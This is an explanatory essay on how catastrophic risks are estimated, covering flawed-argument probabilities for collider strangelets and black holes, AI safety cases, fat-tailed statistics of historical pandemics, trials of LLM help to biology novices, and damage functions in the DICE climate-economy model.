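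This is good evidence that mistakes are common but not that they often overturn conclusions, since a rounding error rarely makes a disaster more likely. The formula depends on how often a risk assessment contains a flaw serious enough to undermine its conclusion. Retractions are a closer measure of this, although Ord and colleagues acknowledge that biomedical papers may be a poor guide to physics. They found no reliable statistics even on calculation errors in risk assessments.

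### Strangelets and the Moon

Around 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up, physicists considered whether it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Theory gave strong reasons to think this was impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays (fast particles from space) cause similar collisions all the time.

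One group used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the derivation. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

The other group, led by the physicist Wit Busza, relied on the Moon's survival. Under the group's most cautious assumptions, this evidence showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that no sane person would find this limit reassuring. A 1 in 10,000 risk to six billion people would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After he objected, the group dropped the phrase and tightened the limit to about 1 in 100,000.

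Kent later guessed at what had gone wrong. If disaster at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would have been e^(−10,000), effectively zero. But if the probability of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk.

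As Kent stressed, both groups had calculated upper limits, and their results are compatible with a true risk of zero. Kent also made an error, giving the tightened limit as 1 in 50,000. The same figure appears in Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on how courts should handle such risks. Kent corrected the error in 2015, after Johnson queried his figures, and it did not affect his argument.

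About five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) identified another gap in the reasoning from nature. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because even if they soon destroyed most planets, all observers would be living on the ones that survived.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent throughout cosmic history, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that natural disasters destroy a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years, and that colliders add at most a one-in-a-trillion chance per year.

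Kent argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this repair was also flawed, because strangelets and black holes cannot destroy a planet before it exists, so its formation date is no evidence of how common they are. He is right about those dangers, although Tegmark and Bostrom also cite the survival of other planets and very old stars. Their argument from dates works better for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which could have destroyed a region before its planets formed.

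Kent also noted that their last step assumes accelerators are at least a thousand times less dangerous than natural collisions, while under cautious assumptions Busza's group could guarantee only a factor of ten. Using the smaller factor would raise the limit from one in a trillion to one in ten billion.

### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for its safety changed. In 1999, physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation,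 a process nobody had observed. A leading expert on black-hole evaporation questioned that theory in 2004, and CERN commissioned new work.

The resulting paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, appeared in 2008 and gave several reasons to think such black holes would be harmless. According to several theories, they should evaporate quickly. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left charged black holes trapped in the Earth, with no visible harm. If they are stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

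Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(X|¬A) · P(¬A) would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality were seriously flawed, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low and called for further analysis by people from several disciplines.

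According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano objected furiously when Ord presented the argument at Oxford that summer, saying he could apply the same one-in-a-thousand chance of error to everything. Ord replied that his analysis concerned only experiments that threaten humanity's survival. *Probing the Improbable* gives a fuller answer, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a plausible mechanism by which this could end the world, so dropping the pencil seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

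Mangano's objection still has some force. A general error rate for scientific papers applies equally to a collider and a pencil, so only P(X|¬A) can distinguish their risks. The case against the collider therefore depends on P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues said the least about.

The LHC has since run and found the Higgs boson without destroying the Earth. This does little to settle the dispute, because Ord had put the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Even at the higher figure, the Earth would survive 9,999 times out of 10,000.

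### When a second argument helps

If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With three such arguments, it is one in a billion. A series of fallback arguments, like the one for the LHC, can therefore be much stronger than any one of them.

Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that some shared assumption is false and undermines all three arguments. The chance that all fail is then about 1 in 10,000, not one in a billion, and further arguments built on the same assumption won't reduce it. Kent pointed out that the evidence from nature about strangelets relies on theoretical assumptions about how they behave, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both the theoretical argument and that evidence.

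People can share assumptions too. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" argue that the danger is real against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) provide a partial check of this kind in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. They reanalysed the problem for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC, using a revised method and additional astronomical evidence, and ruled out the production of stable charged black holes.

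### The term nobody can measure

The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and varies only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

| P(X\|¬A) | Total probability of catastrophe | Share due to a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 50% |
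| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

The formula changes nothing in the last row. A critic of Ord and colleagues could reasonably defend a figure near the bottom of the table. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, it would have to make black holes that do not evaporate, that lose their charge, and that grow quickly in the Earth but do not destroy white dwarfs. A flaw in the argument against one of these steps would not make the others likely.

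P(X|¬A) is roughly what someone would believe about the danger if she had never seen the argument. People who disagree about it are disagreeing about how dangerous such experiments seemed in the first place. Choosing one in a thousand for lack of a better figure does not settle the disagreement. The true figure may be far higher or lower, as *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* warns about guessed probabilities generally, and any error carries through to the total.

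Ord and colleagues considered the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability. They answered that when a calculated probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This is right, but the increase may be too small to matter. They also applied their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take published figures at face value, the estimate in the worked example falls from one in a million to one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the published figure. This calculation allows for a mistake in their method but still uses their guess for P(X|¬A).

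In his legal work, Johnson uses the argument to advise judges. He concludes that a very low calculated probability is virtually meaningless, because the chance of error is so much larger. That goes too far, since a careful calculation can still justify lowering an estimate a thousandfold. But he is right to advise courts to also examine qualitatively how scientists reached the number.

### Arguments about AI

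Some AI researchers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines one about cyberattacks and finds that confidence in its conclusion can fall towards zero when many independent claims must all be true. With twenty such claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36%. The paper suggests supporting a claim with several different arguments, much as Giddings and Mangano did.

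A low P(A) here means the developer has not shown that the system is safe. The probability of harm then depends mostly on P(X|¬A), which may be high or low. A weak safety case is a good reason to test more before release, but it is not an estimate of how likely harm is.

The same reasoning lowers high estimates of disaster. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe, but the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and she would estimate 10% without it. Her overall estimate should be about 81%, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 19%. If the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, her overall estimate falls to about 55%.

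Published probabilities of human extinction, including those from forecasting tournaments, should also be judged by the arguments behind them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about threats to humanity's survival from 13 kinds of hazard. Estimates of how often pandemics occur, for example, depend on the past being a good guide to the future. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed hardly matters to a forecast of a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, but nobody has shown that arguments about a technology that does not yet exist are nearly that reliable.

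## Historical records: estimating pandemics from past events

Biorisk has the best historical record of the three risks. Written accounts of epidemics go back to the plague of Athens in 429 BC, and public death records became common in the seventeenth century. Pandemic analysts can therefore count past cases, which nobody can do for transformative AI.

### The rule of three

An analyst who has seen no event in n years can still put an upper limit on its yearly probability p. The chance of n years in a row without an event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher p would make such a record less than 5% likely, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a century without an event, the limit is about 3% a year, and an event with that yearly probability would be 95% likely to happen in the next century.

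No known epidemic since 429 BC has killed two-thirds of humanity. By the rule of three, about 2,450 years without such an event give a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 800 on its annual probability, or 11.5% per century. The true probability may be far lower, or zero, but the record alone can't show that. The rule assumes that the probability never changed and that someone would have recorded the event.

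Statisticians can do better by fitting a curve to the sizes of smaller epidemics that did happen and using it to estimate the chance of larger ones.

### The average of 72 epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than a thousand people, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the sixth-century plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for almost three-quarters of the deaths. Without the Black Death, the mean would be 3.0 million.

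They estimated the tail from the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The chance that such an epidemic kills more than x people falls roughly as x^(−0.62), so doubling the death toll makes an epidemic only about 1.5 times rarer. Each doubling therefore adds more to the expected deaths than the one before, and the average grows without limit, as the price did in Weitzman's theorem.

The real average can't be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale and converted the result back. Their estimated mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. For all epidemics, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million. A plain sample average is usually too low, as with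 the rare risk in the first section's example.

They concluded that officials should not compare pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, which cannot multiply, and that officials should plan for the extremes rather than the average outcome of an epidemic model. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, extends the second point to any forecast that gives a single number for a pandemic's death toll.

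Two replies used the same data and disputed the fat tail. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) called the evidence inconclusive. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) found that a log-normal distribution fits the tail as well as a power law, or better. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the mean is finite.

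This objection is sound. Even a hundred observations may be too few to tell a normal distribution from a power law, as the earlier comparison showed, and this dataset has about 25. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that their standard error is large enough that the mean could be finite. Their practical advice is better supported than their fitted curve, because three epidemics dominate the average whichever distribution is right.

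### How often, as well as how deadly

Cirillo and Taleb's curve describes only how large epidemics get. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) also estimated how often epidemics occur. They analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, excluding later ones because vaccines and effective treatments changed how they ended. They measured each epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year, and again found a power-law tail, with an exponent of 0.71.

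The number of epidemics in a year varied ninefold over the period, so the estimates use a separate frequency for each twenty years. Around 1918, the chance of a pandemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza was about 1.1% a year. At the rate of outbreaks recorded between 2000 and 2019, the chance is 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, it would rise to once in 127 years.

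The paper's estimate of a 38% chance of living through a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" assumes a life of 100 years and a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was. The factor of eight comes from modelling that suggested some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without lockdowns and other measures. A pandemic with COVID-19's actual intensity has an estimated recurrence time of 59 years, which gives an 82% chance of living through one in 100 years.

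Marani and colleagues give a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for the recurrence of a 1918-scale event. They calculated it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%, which accounts for errors in the records but not for the uncertainty that comes from having so few extreme cases. Only one epidemic in their 345 years of records was as intense as the 1918 influenza, which is compatible with a constant rate anywhere between once in 62 years and once in about 14,000 years. Their interval is much narrower because they fitted a curve that uses smaller epidemics to estimate the frequency of huge ones. The estimate is reliable only if both follow the same curve.

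### Expected deaths and their cost

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) used the insurance industry's method to estimate the expected yearly cost of influenza pandemics. Insurers plot the probability that a year's losses will exceed each possible amount, and the area under that curve is the expected yearly loss. Fan and colleagues based their curve on influenza pandemics since the 1700s and, for severe pandemics, on results from insurers' models.

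"Pandemic risk: how large are the expected losses?" estimates 720,000 expected deaths a year, about 95% of them from severe pandemics. This is a long-run average, and most years have no pandemic at all. Using the value of a statistical life, the paper puts the expected loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income estimated about $80 billion, so most of the total depends on the dollar value assigned to lives.

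One study measures size as deaths, another as deaths per year relative to population, and the third as excess mortality, so their exponents are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Tail exponent | Doubling the size makes a pandemic rarer by | Yearly chance of a 1918-scale pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 1.5 times | no estimate |
| Marani and colleagues | 0.71 | 1.6 times | about 0.25% today |
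| Fan and colleagues | 1.33 | 2.5 times | about 0.5% to 1% |

The estimates for a 1918-scale pandemic differ by a factor of two to four, which is close agreement for a risk of this kind. The exponents matter more for larger pandemics. The expected loss is finite if the exponent is above 1, but if it is below 1, the expected loss depends mostly on where the analyst cuts off the curve, and Fan and colleagues' figure could be much too low.

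A newer approach, simulation, relies less on fitted curves. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of ways a respiratory pandemic might start and spread. Simulations can include pandemics that have never happened, but the sizes of those pandemics depend on the modellers' assumptions about biology and public response.

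### Unreliable death counts

All of these estimates rest on death counts that are often little better than guesses. The sources that Cirillo and Taleb used put the Black Death at 75 to 200 million deaths, the plague of Justinian at 25 to 100 million and the 1918 influenza at 17 to 100 million. Using the highest instead of the lowest figure for the Black Death alone raises the mean death toll of all 72 epidemics from 4.0 to 5.7 million.

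Even the death toll of the 1918 flu pandemic is uncertain. Fan and colleagues note that a global figure of about 20 million is hard to reconcile with the roughly 14 million deaths in India alone, since India had 18% of the world's population. If India's share of deaths had matched its share of population, the global toll would have been 78 million.

Cirillo and Taleb tested whether errors in the death tolls would change their result. They changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, ten thousand times, and each time the tail stayed fat enough to imply an infinite mean. But their sources disagree by much more than 20%. Cirillo and Taleb also report that their conclusions hold if they use all the lowest or all the highest estimates, which is a better test.

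Missing epidemics are harder to deal with. Only 11 of the 72 epidemics began before 1400, in the first three-quarters of the period. Chroniclers presumably recorded the worst epidemics and left out many medium-sized ones, which would make the tail look fatter than it was. Cirillo and Taleb also repeated their analysis after removing up to seven epidemics at random, but this doesn't test for the problem because the missing ones are not a random selection.

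The analyst also has to decide what counts as one epidemic. Marani and colleagues merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, while Cirillo and Taleb listed many local plague outbreaks separately but treated the plague pandemic of 1855 to 1960 as a single event. Entries for ongoing epidemics can also be wrong. Cirillo and Taleb recorded 133,500 deaths from COVID-19 as of April 2020, and the reported toll was above 3.5 million about a year later.

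### Beyond the largest recorded epidemic

Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve implies that an epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths has about a 1 in 90 chance of killing more than a billion people. Lowering the parameter that controls the tail by one standard error, with everything else unchanged, reduces the chance to 1 in 540, and raising it by one standard error increases the chance to 1 in 34. A log-normal curve would give a different figure. The data can't show which curve is right at that size, because the largest epidemic they include, the Black Death, has a central estimate of 137.5 million deaths.

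Marani and colleagues estimated in an April 2021 conference abstract that a pandemic killing most of the global population would now recur in less than 12,000 years on average, assuming a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive. They left this estimate out of the main text of the published paper. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in one year would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense in their data.

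The curve may overstate the chance of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade every countermeasure. Natural selection may also work against a pathogen that is both extremely lethal and extremely contagious. But a pandemic that killed enough people could cause further deaths by stopping food supplies and medical care, and a curve fitted to smaller epidemics would miss those deaths.

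### Records that only survivors can keep

Nobody will ever study a historical record that includes human extinction. This is survivorship bias, the same problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the Earth's survival. If there were many planets like ours, half with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction from disease and half with a one-in-a-thousand chance, 99.8% of the safer planets and 8.6% of the more dangerous ones would still have people on them after 2,450 years, and historians on both kinds of planet would find no extinction in their records.

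The rule of three is unreliable for human extinction because it assumes that the analyst would have been alive to observe the event. Applied to the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, the rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 100,000 a year for extinction from all natural causes. Researchers dispute how much survivorship weakens this argument, because if safe and dangerous planets started with equal populations, survivors would still be more likely to live on a safe one.

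One way around the problem is to study groups whose destruction others would have survived to record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite amphibians and a species of rat on Christmas Island that disease drove to extinction. They also cite Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases at once and had no immunity. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%. These cases show that disease can come close to destroying a human population, but both peoples were small and lived in one region, while humanity is far more numerous and widely spread.

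### Three routes to a risk of extinction

Counting past events gives a reliable estimate of future risk only if the process that causes them stays the same. Every large pandemic whose origin is clear arose naturally, and people have been able to engineer organisms for only about fifty years. Even if the technology had not changed since the 1970s, fifty years without a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen would, by the rule of three, give an upper limit of 6% a year on the probability of one.

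Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore used three other methods to estimate the probability that engineered pathogens or biological weapons will cause human extinction. They present the results as rough first guesses.

The first was a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The survey was informal, and nobody had tested how well the participants judged probabilities.

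The second estimate started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which put the chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four to include other countries. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

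The third estimate was extrapolated from power laws for deaths in terrorism and war. With one biological attack a year, the power law for attacks gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 70,000 that one kills more than 5 billion people. Assuming that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000. A similar calculation for wars, which also required an assumption about how often biological weapons would be responsible, gave a somewhat lower risk.

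| Route | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% (natural) to 2% (engineered) |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power laws for war and terrorism | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the routes measure different things. The bottom of the survey range is for natural pandemics, and the second route covers only one kind of research. The second and third routes also multiply several guesses together, so the result changes in proportion to each one. The third is especially sensitive to its exponent, which is 0.5 for attacks. Raising it to 0.6 would divide the result by about nine, because the curve runs from attacks with a handful of deaths to one with 5 billion.

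The larger reason is that the second and third routes use past data and leave out new technology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard as the main source of future risk. The conference participants could account for new technology, but only by guessing. Readers who think biotechnology will change little have reason to prefer the lower figures, but those who expect it to put weapons within reach of many more people have no data for choosing a number.

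Whether the spread between these estimates matters depends on how much weight future generations get. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion on health systems over a century and assumed that it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1%. If all future generations count equally, this costs between 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved, which is cheap by every route. If future benefits are discounted at 5% a year, the survey figures give $1,300 to $52,000, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care. The other two routes give $190,000 to $16 million, so a government that discounts in this way would find the programme worth its cost only if it relied on the survey.

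### Whether AI is changing the process

Past attacks could be a poor guide to future risk if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help untrained people do laboratory work. LLMs do very well on written tests. One of the researchers behind the trial described below wrote for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without.

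Laboratory results have been much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in mid-2025 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

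Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could also have been chance. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

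The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models do not have a very large effect on ordinary novices, but too few people in either group succeeded to rule out a smaller one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

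The result may not hold for newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether better advice would improve laboratory results. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement.

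AI has also begun to change what specialists can make. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. Nobody can tell from this how likely a dangerous human virus is, but such technology did not exist in any earlier period of the epidemic record.

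A trial of novices cannot measure how much AI helps specialists, and it can easily miss rare successes among novices. Even if none of the 77 people with LLMs had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been as high as almost 4%, by the rule of three. At that rate, nearly 40,000 out of a million people who tried would succeed.

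## Climate-economy models: how extreme warming is represented

Economists have records of past epidemics, but no data on a modern economy in a world 4°C warmer than before industrialization. To estimate what such warming would cost, they use integrated assessment models, which link emissions, warming, economic damage and growth in order to compare policies. The United States and other governments have used these models to decide what monetary value to place on a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions when writing regulations.

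### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

The first version of Nordhaus's DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, dates from around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023, which advances in five-year steps and applies the same chain of equations at each step.

Climate-economy models first calculate emissions, which equal world output multiplied by emissions per unit of output, minus the share that climate policy eliminates. In 2020 that share was about 5%, roughly what a worldwide carbon price of $6 a tonne would achieve.

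The oceans and land absorb some of the carbon emitted, but a smaller share as the total grows. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. DICE-2023 includes a simple version of this effect. Barrage and Nordhaus found that it matches the detailed models closely for small pulses but poorly for very large ones.

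Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.93 more watts of heat per square metre, and in DICE each extra watt eventually warms the surface by 0.764°C. A doubling therefore leads to 3.0°C of warming (3.93 × 0.764), which is the model's climate sensitivity. Barrage and Nordhaus use this one value in their main scenarios, so those scenarios leave out the chance that the true value is 5°C.

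The damage function then turns the temperature rise into a loss of output. If T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, the share of output lost is

Ω = 0.003467 · T²

and the output that remains is

Q = (1 − Ω) · (1 − Λ) · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

where A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and Λ is the share of output that people spend on cutting emissions. People consume part of Q and invest the rest, and the next five-year step begins.

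To compare policies, the modeller converts average consumption in each period into utility, multiplies by population, discounts the result and adds up the periods. A computer searches for the emission cuts that maximise this sum. The modeller can also add one tonne of carbon dioxide to a single year's emissions, trace its effects through the model and add up the discounted consumption that people lose. This total is the social cost of carbon, which is $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies.

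That figure depends heavily on the discount rate, which starts at 4.5% a year and declines over time. At a constant 4.5%, a dollar of damage a century from now counts as 1.2 cents today, and at 2% it counts as almost 14 cents. Barrage and Nordhaus report a social cost of $32 at a constant rate of 5%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%.

The 4.5% discount rate starts from the return on a safe investment, about 2% a year after inflation. Barrage and Nordhaus add half of the 5% premium that investors demand for bearing the economy's ordinary risks, because they presume that cutting emissions tends to pay off more in futures where the economy has done well. This is plausible for moderate warming, since a richer world has more to lose. But in a future that warming has made poor, earlier emission cuts would be most valuable when people had least, like insurance. An economist who took such futures seriously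 would set the discount rate below 2%.

If current policies continue, DICE projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of that year's output. The policy that maximizes welfare in the model limits warming to 2.6°C and the loss to 2.3%.

### Two damage functions

The coefficient 0.003467 comes from an estimate by Barrage and Nordhaus that 3°C of warming would cost 3.1% of world output. They took 1.6 percentage points from published studies of climate damage. The other 1.5 points, almost half of the total, consist of 1 point from a single study of tipping points and 0.5 points from a judgement about what the studies had missed.

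In the working paper that preceded the article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on the damage function at high temperatures. They had fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4°C of warming, and evidence above 4°C is very limited. They defended the range by saying that temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years.

Weitzman proposed a steeper function in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012). He took the function from an earlier version of DICE and added a term that is negligible at low temperatures and enormous at high ones:

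Share of output lost = 1 − 1/[1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

He chose the last term so that half of output would be lost at 6°C and 99% at 12°C.

| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss with Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4.5°C | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 10°C | 34.7% | 96.7% |

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. Up to 3°C, the two functions differ by at most half a per cent of output, far less than economists can measure while recessions, wars and policy changes also affect output. At 6°C, the loss given by one function is four times the loss given by the other.

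Economic growth widens the difference further. If output per head would otherwise grow at 1.5% a year for a century, it would reach 4.4 times today's level. With 10°C of warming, people would still be 2.9 times as rich as people are now under the DICE function, but would have about a seventh of today's income under Weitzman's. Weitzman's theorem concerns outcomes that leave people with almost nothing, so it has little relevance to the DICE result.

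No evidence supports either curve at 10°C. The squared term in DICE is a convenient way to make damage rise faster than temperature, and Weitzman's exponent of 6.754 is the value that makes his curve pass through two points he picked. The DICE figure looks more moderate, but that doesn't make it more reliable. Its function reaches a total loss of output only at 17°C, and that number doesn't come from any study of the effects of such warming.

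Pindyck made this complaint about integrated assessment models generally in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), and answered the title's question "Very little". He argued that modellers choose discount rates arbitrarily, that their damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that economists can learn nothing from the models about the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to worry about carbon. He thought the precise-looking results gave a false impression of knowledge.

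He is right about catastrophe, but the rest of his criticism is now too harsh. Economists have since produced many estimates of how hot years affect harvests, deaths and output, and these partly constrain estimates of the damage from another degree of warming. Barrage and Nordhaus also defend simple models as a way to see how the parts of the climate-economy system interact. DICE shows, for example, that lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the social cost of carbon by fifteen, an effect that would be hard to work out by intuition.

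### Climate sensitivity since Weitzman's estimate

The disagreement between the two curves matters more if very high temperatures are more likely. Weitzman's average of older studies gave a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 7°C. The IPCC's latest assessment has a much thinner upper tail. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the assessment as a central estimate of 3°C, with a 90% chance that the true value is between 2°C and 5°C, a 5% chance that it is below 2°C and a 5% chance that it is above 5°C.

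Weitzman also allowed for carbon escaping from warming soils, which raised his 7°C figure to about 11.5°C. The same adjustment raises 5°C to about 6.9°C. His assumption of a 5% chance of more than 10°C no longer looks reasonable for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but high enough emissions could still cause that much warming. This would take about ten times the pre-industrial concentration if climate sensitivity is 3°C, or four times if it is 5°C.

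The range doesn't determine how likely each temperature above 5°C is. A log-normal curve with a median of 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C gives about a 1 in 19,000 chance of exceeding 10°C, while a power law with an exponent of 3 and the same 5% chance of exceeding 5°C gives a 1 in 160 chance. The tail has moved closer to the centre since 2007, but modellers still have to choose its shape.

*Parasol Lost*, which the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (a British professional body) published with the University of Exeter in January 2026, argues that climate sensitivity is towards the top of the IPCC's range. In the report, Trust and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence. Satellites show that the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has doubled in recent decades, and climate models with low sensitivity do not reproduce this. Some studies of ancient climates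 also suggest high sensitivity. Finally, warming has sped up from about 0.18°C per decade since the 1970s to 0.27°C in the last ten years.

Aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, connect the first and third of these. They reflect sunlight and have offset about 0.5°C of warming. If they have offset more than scientists thought, greenhouse gases must have had a stronger warming effect than the temperature record suggests, and the extra warming will appear as the air gets cleaner.

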